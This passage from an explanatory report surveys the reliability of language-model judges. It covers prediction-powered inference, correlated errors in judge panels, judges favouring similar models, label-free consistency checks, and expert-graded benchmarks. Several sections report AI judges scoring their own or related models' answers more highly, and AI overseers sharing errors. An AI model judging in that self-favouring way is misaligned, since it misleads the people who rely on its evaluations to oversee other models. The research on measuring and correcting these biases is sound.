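| Agreement rate | 80% | 95% |
| Score given to the candidate | 80% | 77% |
| Judge bias | 0 | −3 points |
| Correlation with true scores | 0.375 | 0.86 |
| Sample efficiency factor | 1.16 | 3.7 |
| Labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge | about 860 | about 270 |

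Out of 100 answers, the weaker judge passes 70 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The covariance is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.06, and both sets of scores have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The correlation is therefore 0.06/0.16 = 0.375, and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.375²), or about 1.16. With this judge's help, 1,000 labels give the same precision as about 1,164 labels alone. Without the weight λ, they would give the precision of only 800, because the judge disagrees with the experts on 20 of the 100 answers.

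The judge saves few labels even though it has no bias, because the company doesn't know that the bias is zero. If it did, it could use the judge's score and skip the labels. Instead, it has to estimate the bias from labels, and with a judge that makes so many mistakes, that takes nearly as many labels as estimating the candidate's score directly.

The stronger judge saves almost three quarters of the human labels, even though it is biased, but the company would still need about 270. Without any human labels, it would report a score of 77% instead of 80%. Having the judge grade a million more answers would make the company more confident in the 77% without correcting the error.

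### The factor-of-two limit

The main theorem covers a judge whose agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than *b*, the share of answers the candidate gets right. Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so the sample efficiency factor is at most 2.

A program that passed every answer would agree with the experts at a rate of exactly *b*, so the theorem applies to judges that agree with them no more often than this program would. The program checks nothing, but it becomes hard to beat as candidates improve. If a new model is right 95% of the time, a judge that misjudges 6% of its answers agrees with the experts less often than the program does.

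The most useful judge of this kind fails all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. If a candidate is right 80% of the time, the judge fails 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones in every 100. Every answer it passes is right, but so are half the answers it fails. Its factor is 2*b*, which is 1.6 for this candidate and 1.9 for one that is right 95% of the time.

Judges that make fewer mistakes than the candidate have a higher limit. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the candidate, where ε is less than 1, the factor can be at most 2/ε. The stronger judge in the table is wrong on 5% of answers and the candidate on 20%, so ε is one quarter and the limit is 8, more than twice the actual factor of 3.7.

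The theorem assumes that the labels are correct, that they come from a random sample of the answers being evaluated, and that each answer is scored as either right or wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that report a probability, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

They also assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. This is why they expect the limit to apply at the frontier, where the candidate may be more capable than any available judge, though the assumption isn't part of the proof. If judging is much easier than answering, a judge can have an agreement rate above *b* even for a candidate more capable than itself. They name this as an exception to their result, along with tasks that have plenty of data for training a specialized judge. Companies also deploy many cheap, weaker models, and using a leading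 model to judge these can save more human labels.

Some tests are so hard that even the best models get most questions wrong. The theorem as stated doesn't cover a candidate that is right 30% of the time, because the judge's agreement rate would have to be both above 50% and below 30%. But swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" doesn't change the strength of the correlation, so the factor is still at most 2 if the judge's agreement rate is between 50% and 70%. A program that marked every answer wrong would have an agreement rate of 70%.

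### How much judges have saved in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for models available in 2024. On MMLU, where the judges graded each candidate's answers against their own answers, the factor was below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's factor came close to 2 for some candidates but never reached it, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another.

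They then replaced Llama 3.1 405B's single choice on each MMLU question with the probability it assigned to the candidate's choice. This consistently raised the factor, bringing it slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model. They also looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. The factor stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

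These figures are a poor guide to the savings from a current judge, because both judges and candidates have improved. The formulas still apply, but someone has to measure the correlation again. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of chatbot comparisons. If people and the judge each prefer the first answer about half the time, the correlation is about 2 × 0.68 − 1, or 0.36, which gives a factor of about 1.15. The theorem's limit of 2 doesn't apply to this judge, because its agreement rate is well above 50%, but the judge would still save few labels.

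The benefit was somewhat larger in a test on search results. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human annotations with Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments to estimate how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Variance is the square of the standard error, so it fell by a factor of about 1.6, and the 30 annotations gave as precise an estimate as almost 50 would have given alone. In a separate test on a live system, 100 human labels were enough for the method to pick the best of three versions, and a trial with real customers confirmed the ranking.

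In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used six machine translation datasets to compare three ways of measuring the difference between two systems: automatic scores alone, human scores alone, and both combined through prediction-powered inference. When the automatic scores came from a scorer built on a language model and were used alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The intervals were narrow because the scorer had rated so many translations, but they were often centered on the wrong value. Prediction-powered inference produced intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

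Gao, Sicilia and Shi point out that the share of labels saved is about ρ². When comparing two systems, ρ is the correlation between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their automatic scores. They also found that people should usually rate both systems on the same inputs. Rating them on different inputs raised the variance of the combined estimate by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Making up for that variance could take more labels than the judge saves.

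### Choosing which answers people label

The factor-of-two limit assumes that people label a random sample. A company can often do better by using the judge's scores to choose which answers people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on datasets that people had already fully labeled. They hid the labels and let each method request a limited number.

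The simplest method sorted the answers into ten groups by judge score and had people label the same share of each group. The estimate was the average of the human labels, with each group weighted by its size. The judge's scores affected which answers people labeled but weren't included in the average. On chatbot preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without this grouping. For one question-answering system, it was almost three times as high on a test of whether cited evidence supported the system's answers.

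Once the answers were grouped, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Both methods use the same information, so a company can't add their separate savings together. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with grouping alone, which is also much easier to explain to whoever approves the result.

Sending people more of the answers the judge is unsure about halved the error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to its top group of answers, but people accepted only 77% of them. The method relied on the judge's confidence, so it cut the number of labels for that group from 25 to 5, even though those answers needed checking.

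The limit applies only to unbiased methods, so another approach is to accept a small bias in return for a more precise estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. It then finds the candidate's failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping the judge's error rates within those ranges. This prevents a handful of unusual labels from making the judge look far better or worse than it is.

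The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard corrections, and by up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The benefit was largest when labels were scarce. A company with thousands of labels has less reason to use the method, because if a range leaves out the true error rate, the resulting bias doesn't go away with more data.

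People also have to label answers to find out whether a judge is good enough to use. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to choose those answers. It draws 20 random samples and calculates how closely the judge's scores agree with the other models' scores in each one. People then label only the sample in which this agreement is closest to its level on the full dataset.

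On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer labels than a random sample to reach the same accuracy. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50. At $500 an hour and five minutes per label, that saves about $1,042. However, it beat a random sample in only 54% of individual trials. Unell and colleagues think it fails when the sample represents how models agree with one another but not how the judge agrees with people.

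*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to leaderboards that use earlier votes to decide which models people should compare next. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, warns that a confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A company that keeps buying labels until its new model comes out ahead can't rely on the usual interval, no matter how good its judge is.

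### Reusing labels for a new model

All these savings apply to evaluating one model or one set of models. A company that releases a new chatbot every few months would save much more if it could label answers once and reuse the labels.

This works for reference answers, which can be reused whenever the same question is asked. But a human verdict applies only to the answer that was judged, and a new model will write a different one. Prediction-powered inference needs human verdicts on the new model's own answers because the judge's bias can vary from model to model.

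An older formula seems to avoid this problem. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to a judge, it estimates the candidate's true score as

(judge's score + *q* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and half of wrong ones, and it passes 77% of a candidate's answers. The candidate's estimated accuracy is (0.77 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.27/0.45, or 60%. The company needs human labels to estimate the judge's two rates, *p* and *q*, but it doesn't need labels on this candidate's answers if both rates are the same for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the formula then stays correct even if the proportion of right answers is very different in the new set, while prediction-powered inference can become biased if it uses the old labels.

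But the rates may change. A new model may make mistakes that are harder to notice, so that the judge passes 70% of its wrong answers instead of 50%. If this model is also right 60% of the time, the judge passes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 85% of its answers. With the old rates, the formula estimates its accuracy at 78%, 18 points too high. The formula would correctly estimate 70% for an older model that is right 70% of the time, so the company would replace that model with the less accurate new one.

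Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this reversal. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and measured the judge's quality as *p* + *q* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using the same correction for both models ranked the better one lower, with a confidence interval that made the wrong result look certain.

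On mathematics questions, the judges treated the two models more alike, and the corrections worked better. Fiedler concludes that companies can share labels between models after checking that the judge's quality is similar for each. But this check requires labels on each model's answers, which removes much of the saving. Any difference in how a judge treats the models also causes a larger error when the judge is poor, because the formula divides by *p* + *q* − 1. In the example above, the judge's score was eight points higher than expected from the old rates, and dividing by 0.45 turned this into an error of 18 points.

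Without human labels, correcting a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make it worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of summaries in which the longer ones tended to be better, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and human score. Correcting the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. Whether that preference is a bias or good judgment depends on the task, and a company needs human labels to find out.

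### The dispute over search engines

Search researchers have reused human labels for decades. In the evaluations run by TREC, a conference series organized by NIST, people decide which documents are relevant to each query. These labels don't depend on which search engine found the documents, so researchers can use them to test engines built later. But a new engine may find documents that nobody has judged, and *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) notes that this can make the evaluation unfair. A language model could label those documents in seconds, and some researchers think it could do all the labeling.

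Good evidence supports using models to judge relevance. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites research in which models' relevance labels correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than crowdworkers'. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that models are often more consistent with themselves than people are. Another argument is that wrong labels can do little harm. Researchers mostly want to know which search engine is best, and mistakes that affect all engines equally don't change the ranking.

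Comparisons of whole rankings largely support this. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large study using UMBRELA, an open tool that has a language model label documents. Ranking search systems by its labels gave much the same order as the reference labels, although the match was weaker for individual topics. *NormasTCU* (2026) found that model labels were good enough to compare systems on measures that give more credit for relevant documents near the top of the results, but not on a simple count of relevant documents in the first ten. The paper still treats labels from several human experts as the gold standard, but suggests that a model may be a reasonable choice when the alternative is a single person.

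Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, objects that this evidence comes from past search systems and may not apply to future ones. In Dietz's argument, a judge first ranks existing systems the way people do, and most of those systems don't contain a judge. Developers then notice that a judge is useful inside a search engine, for example to reorder results before users see them. The improvement is real, since human assessors found several systems better after researchers used UMBRELA to reorder the results that teams had submitted to TREC in 2024.

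When the same judge, or a similar one, evaluates these new systems, it is scoring results that a judge has already selected for the same qualities, so it gives them high scores whether or not people would. Dietz compares this to declaring the top 20 results of BM25, a classic search method, to be the relevant documents. BM25 would then get a perfect score even if its results were poor. If developers keep choosing whatever scores best, systems drift toward what judges score highly, and companies may end up adopting worse systems.

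Something similar happened in the 2022 experiments with a gold reward model, where the proxy's score kept rising after the true score had begun to fall. But developers can cause Dietz's spiral just by building judges into their products because the judges work, even if nobody trains a system against them.

The old human labels can't reveal this problem, because they show only that the judge was right about the old systems. Dietz therefore wants people to label results from current systems in every round of evaluation. Technical fixes such as combining several judges or varying their prompts may not last, since developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz argues that nobody can build human judgment into a search engine in the same way. Developers can train a model to imitate it, but fresh labels from people would still show where the imitation had gone wrong.

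Dietz cites several studies in which judges became unreliable when the evaluated system also used a judge. The larger claim, that the whole field will drift this way, is a prediction. Researchers could test it by comparing judges' rankings with people's each year to see whether agreement falls as more systems contain judges. The studies that favor replacing assessors can't settle the question unless they include such systems, and a judge that passed this year might still fail on next year's systems.

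The two sides differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Researchers could use a judge for most of the labeling and have people label a sample from each new group of systems. In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Dietz also recommends having experts list the facts a good answer must contain, the alternative to rubber-stamping described earlier. Like a reference answer, such a list is tied to the question, so it can be reused for many systems and stay useful longer than verdicts. It protects against the spiral only if a model couldn't have guessed its contents, and Dietz acknowledges that such lists are getting harder for people to write.

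## Can AI models check one another instead?

Human labels are expensive, especially if every new model needs fresh ones, so developers may want to use more AI models instead. Several judges from different companies could vote on each answer. The majority can overrule a judge's mistake only if most of the other judges don't share it, and in most experiments so far, judges have often made the same mistakes.

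### Why independent mistakes would make a vote reliable

The hope that AI models can check one another draws on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as more voters join.

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. With three independent judges, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine independent judges, it is right about 90% of the time. But if all nine are wrong on exactly the same answers, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

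In 2024 Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. They didn't measure how independent the judges were, and the theorem applies only to independent judges.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this independence directly in a panel of nine models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer), including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

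Kohli then calculated how strongly the errors of each two judges were correlated. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Across all 36 pairs of judges, the average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Averaging the nine judges' votes cancels out about as much random error as averaging two independent votes. Adding judges wouldn't help much. Five judges already provide the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes, and an unlimited number with the same average correlation would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

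Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers. The last row of the table shows simulated results for judges with the same error rates but independent errors.

| | MNLI (main test) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
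| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Panel, if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on the main test and lost to it on the others. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items of the main test, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. That is about one error in 11 unanimous verdicts, while equally accurate judges who erred independently would make about one in 5,000.

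The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because a company can't know which judge is best without human labels. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0% is 4.5 points better than a company could expect from picking one at random. That is a real benefit, though far smaller than the 26-point gain the panel would have had if the judges' errors were independent.

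More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on the main test by only 0.2 points, even though Kohli used the human labels to set the weights. Rewording the question barely changed the number of effective votes. Having the judges reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, perhaps because the judges reasoned their way to the same mistakes.

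### Are the shared errors really errors?

Kohli's main test may count reasonable answers as errors. Many of its items are ambiguous, and at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. The "correct" answer is whatever most of the people chose. Suppose 55 people say that the first sentence implies the second, and 45 say that it neither implies nor contradicts it. If all nine judges side with the 45, Kohli counts nine errors, even though the judges' reading may be reasonable.

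On those 179 clearer items, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, more than 2.18 but far fewer than nine. On RewardBench, where the labels didn't come from a crowd vote, it was worth 1.99. Ambiguity therefore explains only a small part of the correlation.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, took the objection further by not assuming a single correct answer. They gave 32 judges the same three kinds of language task and compared the share of judges that chose each answer with the share of people who did. On the three tasks, the judges matched the full group of 100 people as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would on average. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth about two votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges.

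These results show that a large panel of models can't stand in for a varied group of people, but they don't mean that three or four people would give better verdicts than 32 models. If every judge picked the most popular human answer, the panel's majority verdict would always match the crowd's, but the panel would score badly on this measure because it would miss the minority view. On a test of whether online comments were toxic, another panel of 32 judges did only as well as about 1.5 people.

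Judges also share errors on questions with an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

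Some of the answers counted as shared errors probably aren't wrong, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of judge was confidently wrong, and found that three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of the errors. But of the 72 cases that several people had rated, the raters were unanimous on only 10. When all the models disagree with a divided group of people, someone still has to decide whether the models are wrong.

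### When a panel does help

Voting can work well when judges' errors are less alike. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) studies problems where each model produces a final answer and the most common one wins. It finds that voting can beat models trained to score the steps of a solution, and that the deciding factor is how differently the models err. This makes sense in mathematics, where a problem may have one right answer and many wrong ones. Two models that err separately are unlikely to reach the same wrong number, whereas two models that both get a yes-no question wrong must give the same answer.

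A panel with few effective votes can still be the best judge available. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it beat every one of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

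This suggests choosing judges from different developers, which is sensible but may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. The share that both accept is then 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using judges that each accept 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

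Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. They used simple classifiers to tell from each model's internal activity whether it would label a claim true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both would label true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge's accuracy usually matters more than whether it comes from another company.

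Li, Yu and Li found that the best panel included some less accurate judges. They started with the top five or seven judges and replaced at most two with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made its errors considerably more varied. But the researchers needed human labels to find these swaps, so the method still depends on people.

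A more direct remedy is to check some of the panel's verdicts against evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests when agreement among judges stops being good evidence that a factual claim is true, and sends the riskier approvals to a checker that consults sources. This avoids relying on another model that may share the judges' misconception.

### Judges favor models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors also affect which candidate models score well, because a judge without an answer key tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this effect.

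They first needed a way to say how similar two models are. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right, so the researchers' measure, called CAPA, corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

The observed agreement, *c*ₒ, is the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected agreement, *c*ₑ, is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would pick the same option if each spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

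For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time if they were independent. Both would be wrong 4% of the time and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 82% of questions, CAPA is (0.82 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.48. Independent models would score 0, and identical models that were certain of every answer would score 1.

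Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models to difficult questions in subjects such as science and law. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers measured the models' true accuracy using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

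In one case, the judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order. Leaderboards often leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid bias, but this doesn't prevent bias toward models similar to the judge.

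The problem may be getting worse. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend does not arise only because strong models have mainly hard questions left to fail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend in a study whose largest collection had 349 models. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

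Faulty answer keys could explain part of this trend. If a key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer will be marked as making the same error, while weaker models will give various wrong answers. Both studies also relied mostly on multiple-choice tests and on models that are now old, but the somewhat newer models in Kohli's panel also shared many errors.

### Are stronger judges fairer to their own rivals?

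A model has the most obvious conflict of interest when it judges its own answers. It may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by using only pairs of answers that were about equally good.

Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both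 times when neither was its own, to account for general tendencies such as a preference for a certain style.

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of comparisons, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

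Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and how much it favored its own answers when judging. They also tested whether each model could recognize the better of two answers that differed greatly in quality. Thirteen models passed by choosing correctly at least 80% of the time. Of these, six clearly favored their own answers, four clearly favored other models' answers, and three were roughly fair. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models are often more biased, but these results support only the weaker conclusion that a capable judge isn't necessarily a fair one.

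Even that conclusion relies on two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which answers were equally good. If the judges underrated LongCat's answers, LongCat would look biased even when it was right to prefer its own. Three human experts checked 1,000 answers, chosen because many were close in quality, and their groupings agreed with the AI judges' on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable support for the judges' decisions, but they could still contain errors that consistently help or hurt one model.

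Oddly for a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 picked the clearly better answer only 55% of the time, barely above chance. It may have scored badly because the prompt required a single-letter reply and the model is built to reason at length. The paper's figures for separate types of question are also inconsistent with one another, so the overall figures are safer to use.

The bias can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four model families and found that judges in all four favored their own. Much of the effect was related to how likely the judge considered an answer's wording, which suggests that judges may partly be rewarding familiar text. A company could therefore exclude a model from judging itself and still give an advantage to other models in its family.

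Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having AI judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. This lowered the bias by an average of 31.5% across four biased models. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first reduced the bias less reliably and sometimes increased it slightly.

### Tests that need no human labels

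A checker can spot some of a judge's mistakes without knowing the right answer. If a judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. The same is true if its verdict changes when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. A judge can also contradict itself across several comparisons, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

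In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, a test that measures how much AI judges contradict themselves. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. One score is how often swapping the order changes the verdict. Another is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the six answers to form a consistent ranking. If a consistent ranking exists, at least that many verdicts must be wrong.

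Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs and GPT-5's chat version on 14% when the answers came from six models of very different ability. The figures rose to 25% and 44% when all six answers came from the same model and so were closer in quality. A full test costs less than $7, while Feng and colleagues estimate that the same number of human comparisons would cost about $82,000.

Across 13 judges, inconsistency was also strongly correlated with error rates on two benchmarks with known answers (0.79 to 0.89). This makes the test useful for ruling out bad judges. But the 13 ranged from small, old models to leading ones, and it is easier to find a correlation across such a wide range than to tell which of two good judges is better. Although the test itself doesn't need labels, Feng and colleagues needed labeled benchmarks to show that it worked.

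The main weakness of these tests is that a judge can be wrong without contradicting itself. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two opposite claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A judge that accepts both contradicts itself, but a judge that accepts only the second gives consistent answers and is still wrong.

Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so anyone can detect the error without knowing which number is larger. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, which looks exactly like agreement on the right answer.

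Contradictions among the claims that judges accept establish a minimum number of shared errors, but they can't rule out that everything else the judges agreed on is also false. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the unlabeled verdicts can rule this out without some assumption about which claims are true. On three of their datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions alone proved only minimums of 2% to 11%.

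Making a judge more consistent can hide its mistakes instead of correcting them. Feng and colleagues reduced order-related contradictions by 16% by having each judge write a rubric once and apply it to every pair of answers. A good rubric probably improves the verdicts too, but one with the wrong criteria will lead the judge to make the same mistakes more reliably.

Asking a judge the same question again is an even weaker test. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges scored 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97% of answers and the other for 92%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. The answers came from a very small, outdated model, and stronger judges might do better, but the experiment shows that a judge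 can be consistent without being accurate. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, and in their much larger test, Norman and colleagues found that judges with stable verdicts often had a severe bias toward answers in a particular position.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) show a sensible use for checks of this kind in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They were developing an AI coach for dental hygiene students and had five models judge its feedback. Before involving any experts, they looked for missing scores, compared the judges with one another and tested for favoritism toward related models. They found that some of the coach's answers were cut off, and that one judge reported invented facts in the coach's feedback that no other judge found. Two judges that could run on the school's own computers also scored much like the commercial ones.

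The checks couldn't show whether the coach's advice was correct. Claude had written all the training examples and reference answers, and no dental hygienist had reviewed them. DeShong and colleagues warn that judges who share a bias can agree and still be inaccurate. Their last step, which they haven't carried out yet, is therefore to have experts grade the feedback without seeing the judges' scores.

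## Where are human raters still the reference standard?

In most professional fields, researchers still check judge models against experts' grades, which DeShong and colleagues left for their last step. As of late 2026, people set the standard for business documents, freelance projects, counseling and legal writing. Judge models sometimes agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with one another, but they have also given high marks to work that experts failed. They do best when someone has broken the task into requirements that can be checked one at a time, and worst when polished writing hides poor reasoning.

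### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one, an accountant prepares the profit and loss statement for a music tour. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged structure, style and formatting as well as accuracy. Three graders assessed each of a model's three attempts at a task, so testing one model took 1,980 comparisons, which averaged more than an hour each. In 47.6% of comparisons, the graders preferred the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, or called it a tie. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally named itself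 and Claude often wrote in the first person.

Because this is so expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Both figures are averages of

agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|

where *H* and *A* are the two verdicts, scored 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. A tie and a win therefore count as half an agreement. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so both figures are less impressive than they look. Measured from that floor, the automated grader gets about three quarters as far as a human expert.

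The average also doesn't show where the grader is weak. It matched the experts less well on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with models' tendency to favor their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's, but developers mostly need a grader for their newest and strongest models. The grader also couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison by experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

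Some researchers have replaced expert graders with AI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, and counts a GDPval task as a success if a judge model rates the AI's work at least as good as the expert's. Three small judge models agreed exactly with one another in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases, a higher rate than the experts reached on an easier measure that gives half credit for near misses. But the models may agree because they share errors, and if they rate AI work more highly than experts do, the estimate of its economic value will be too high.

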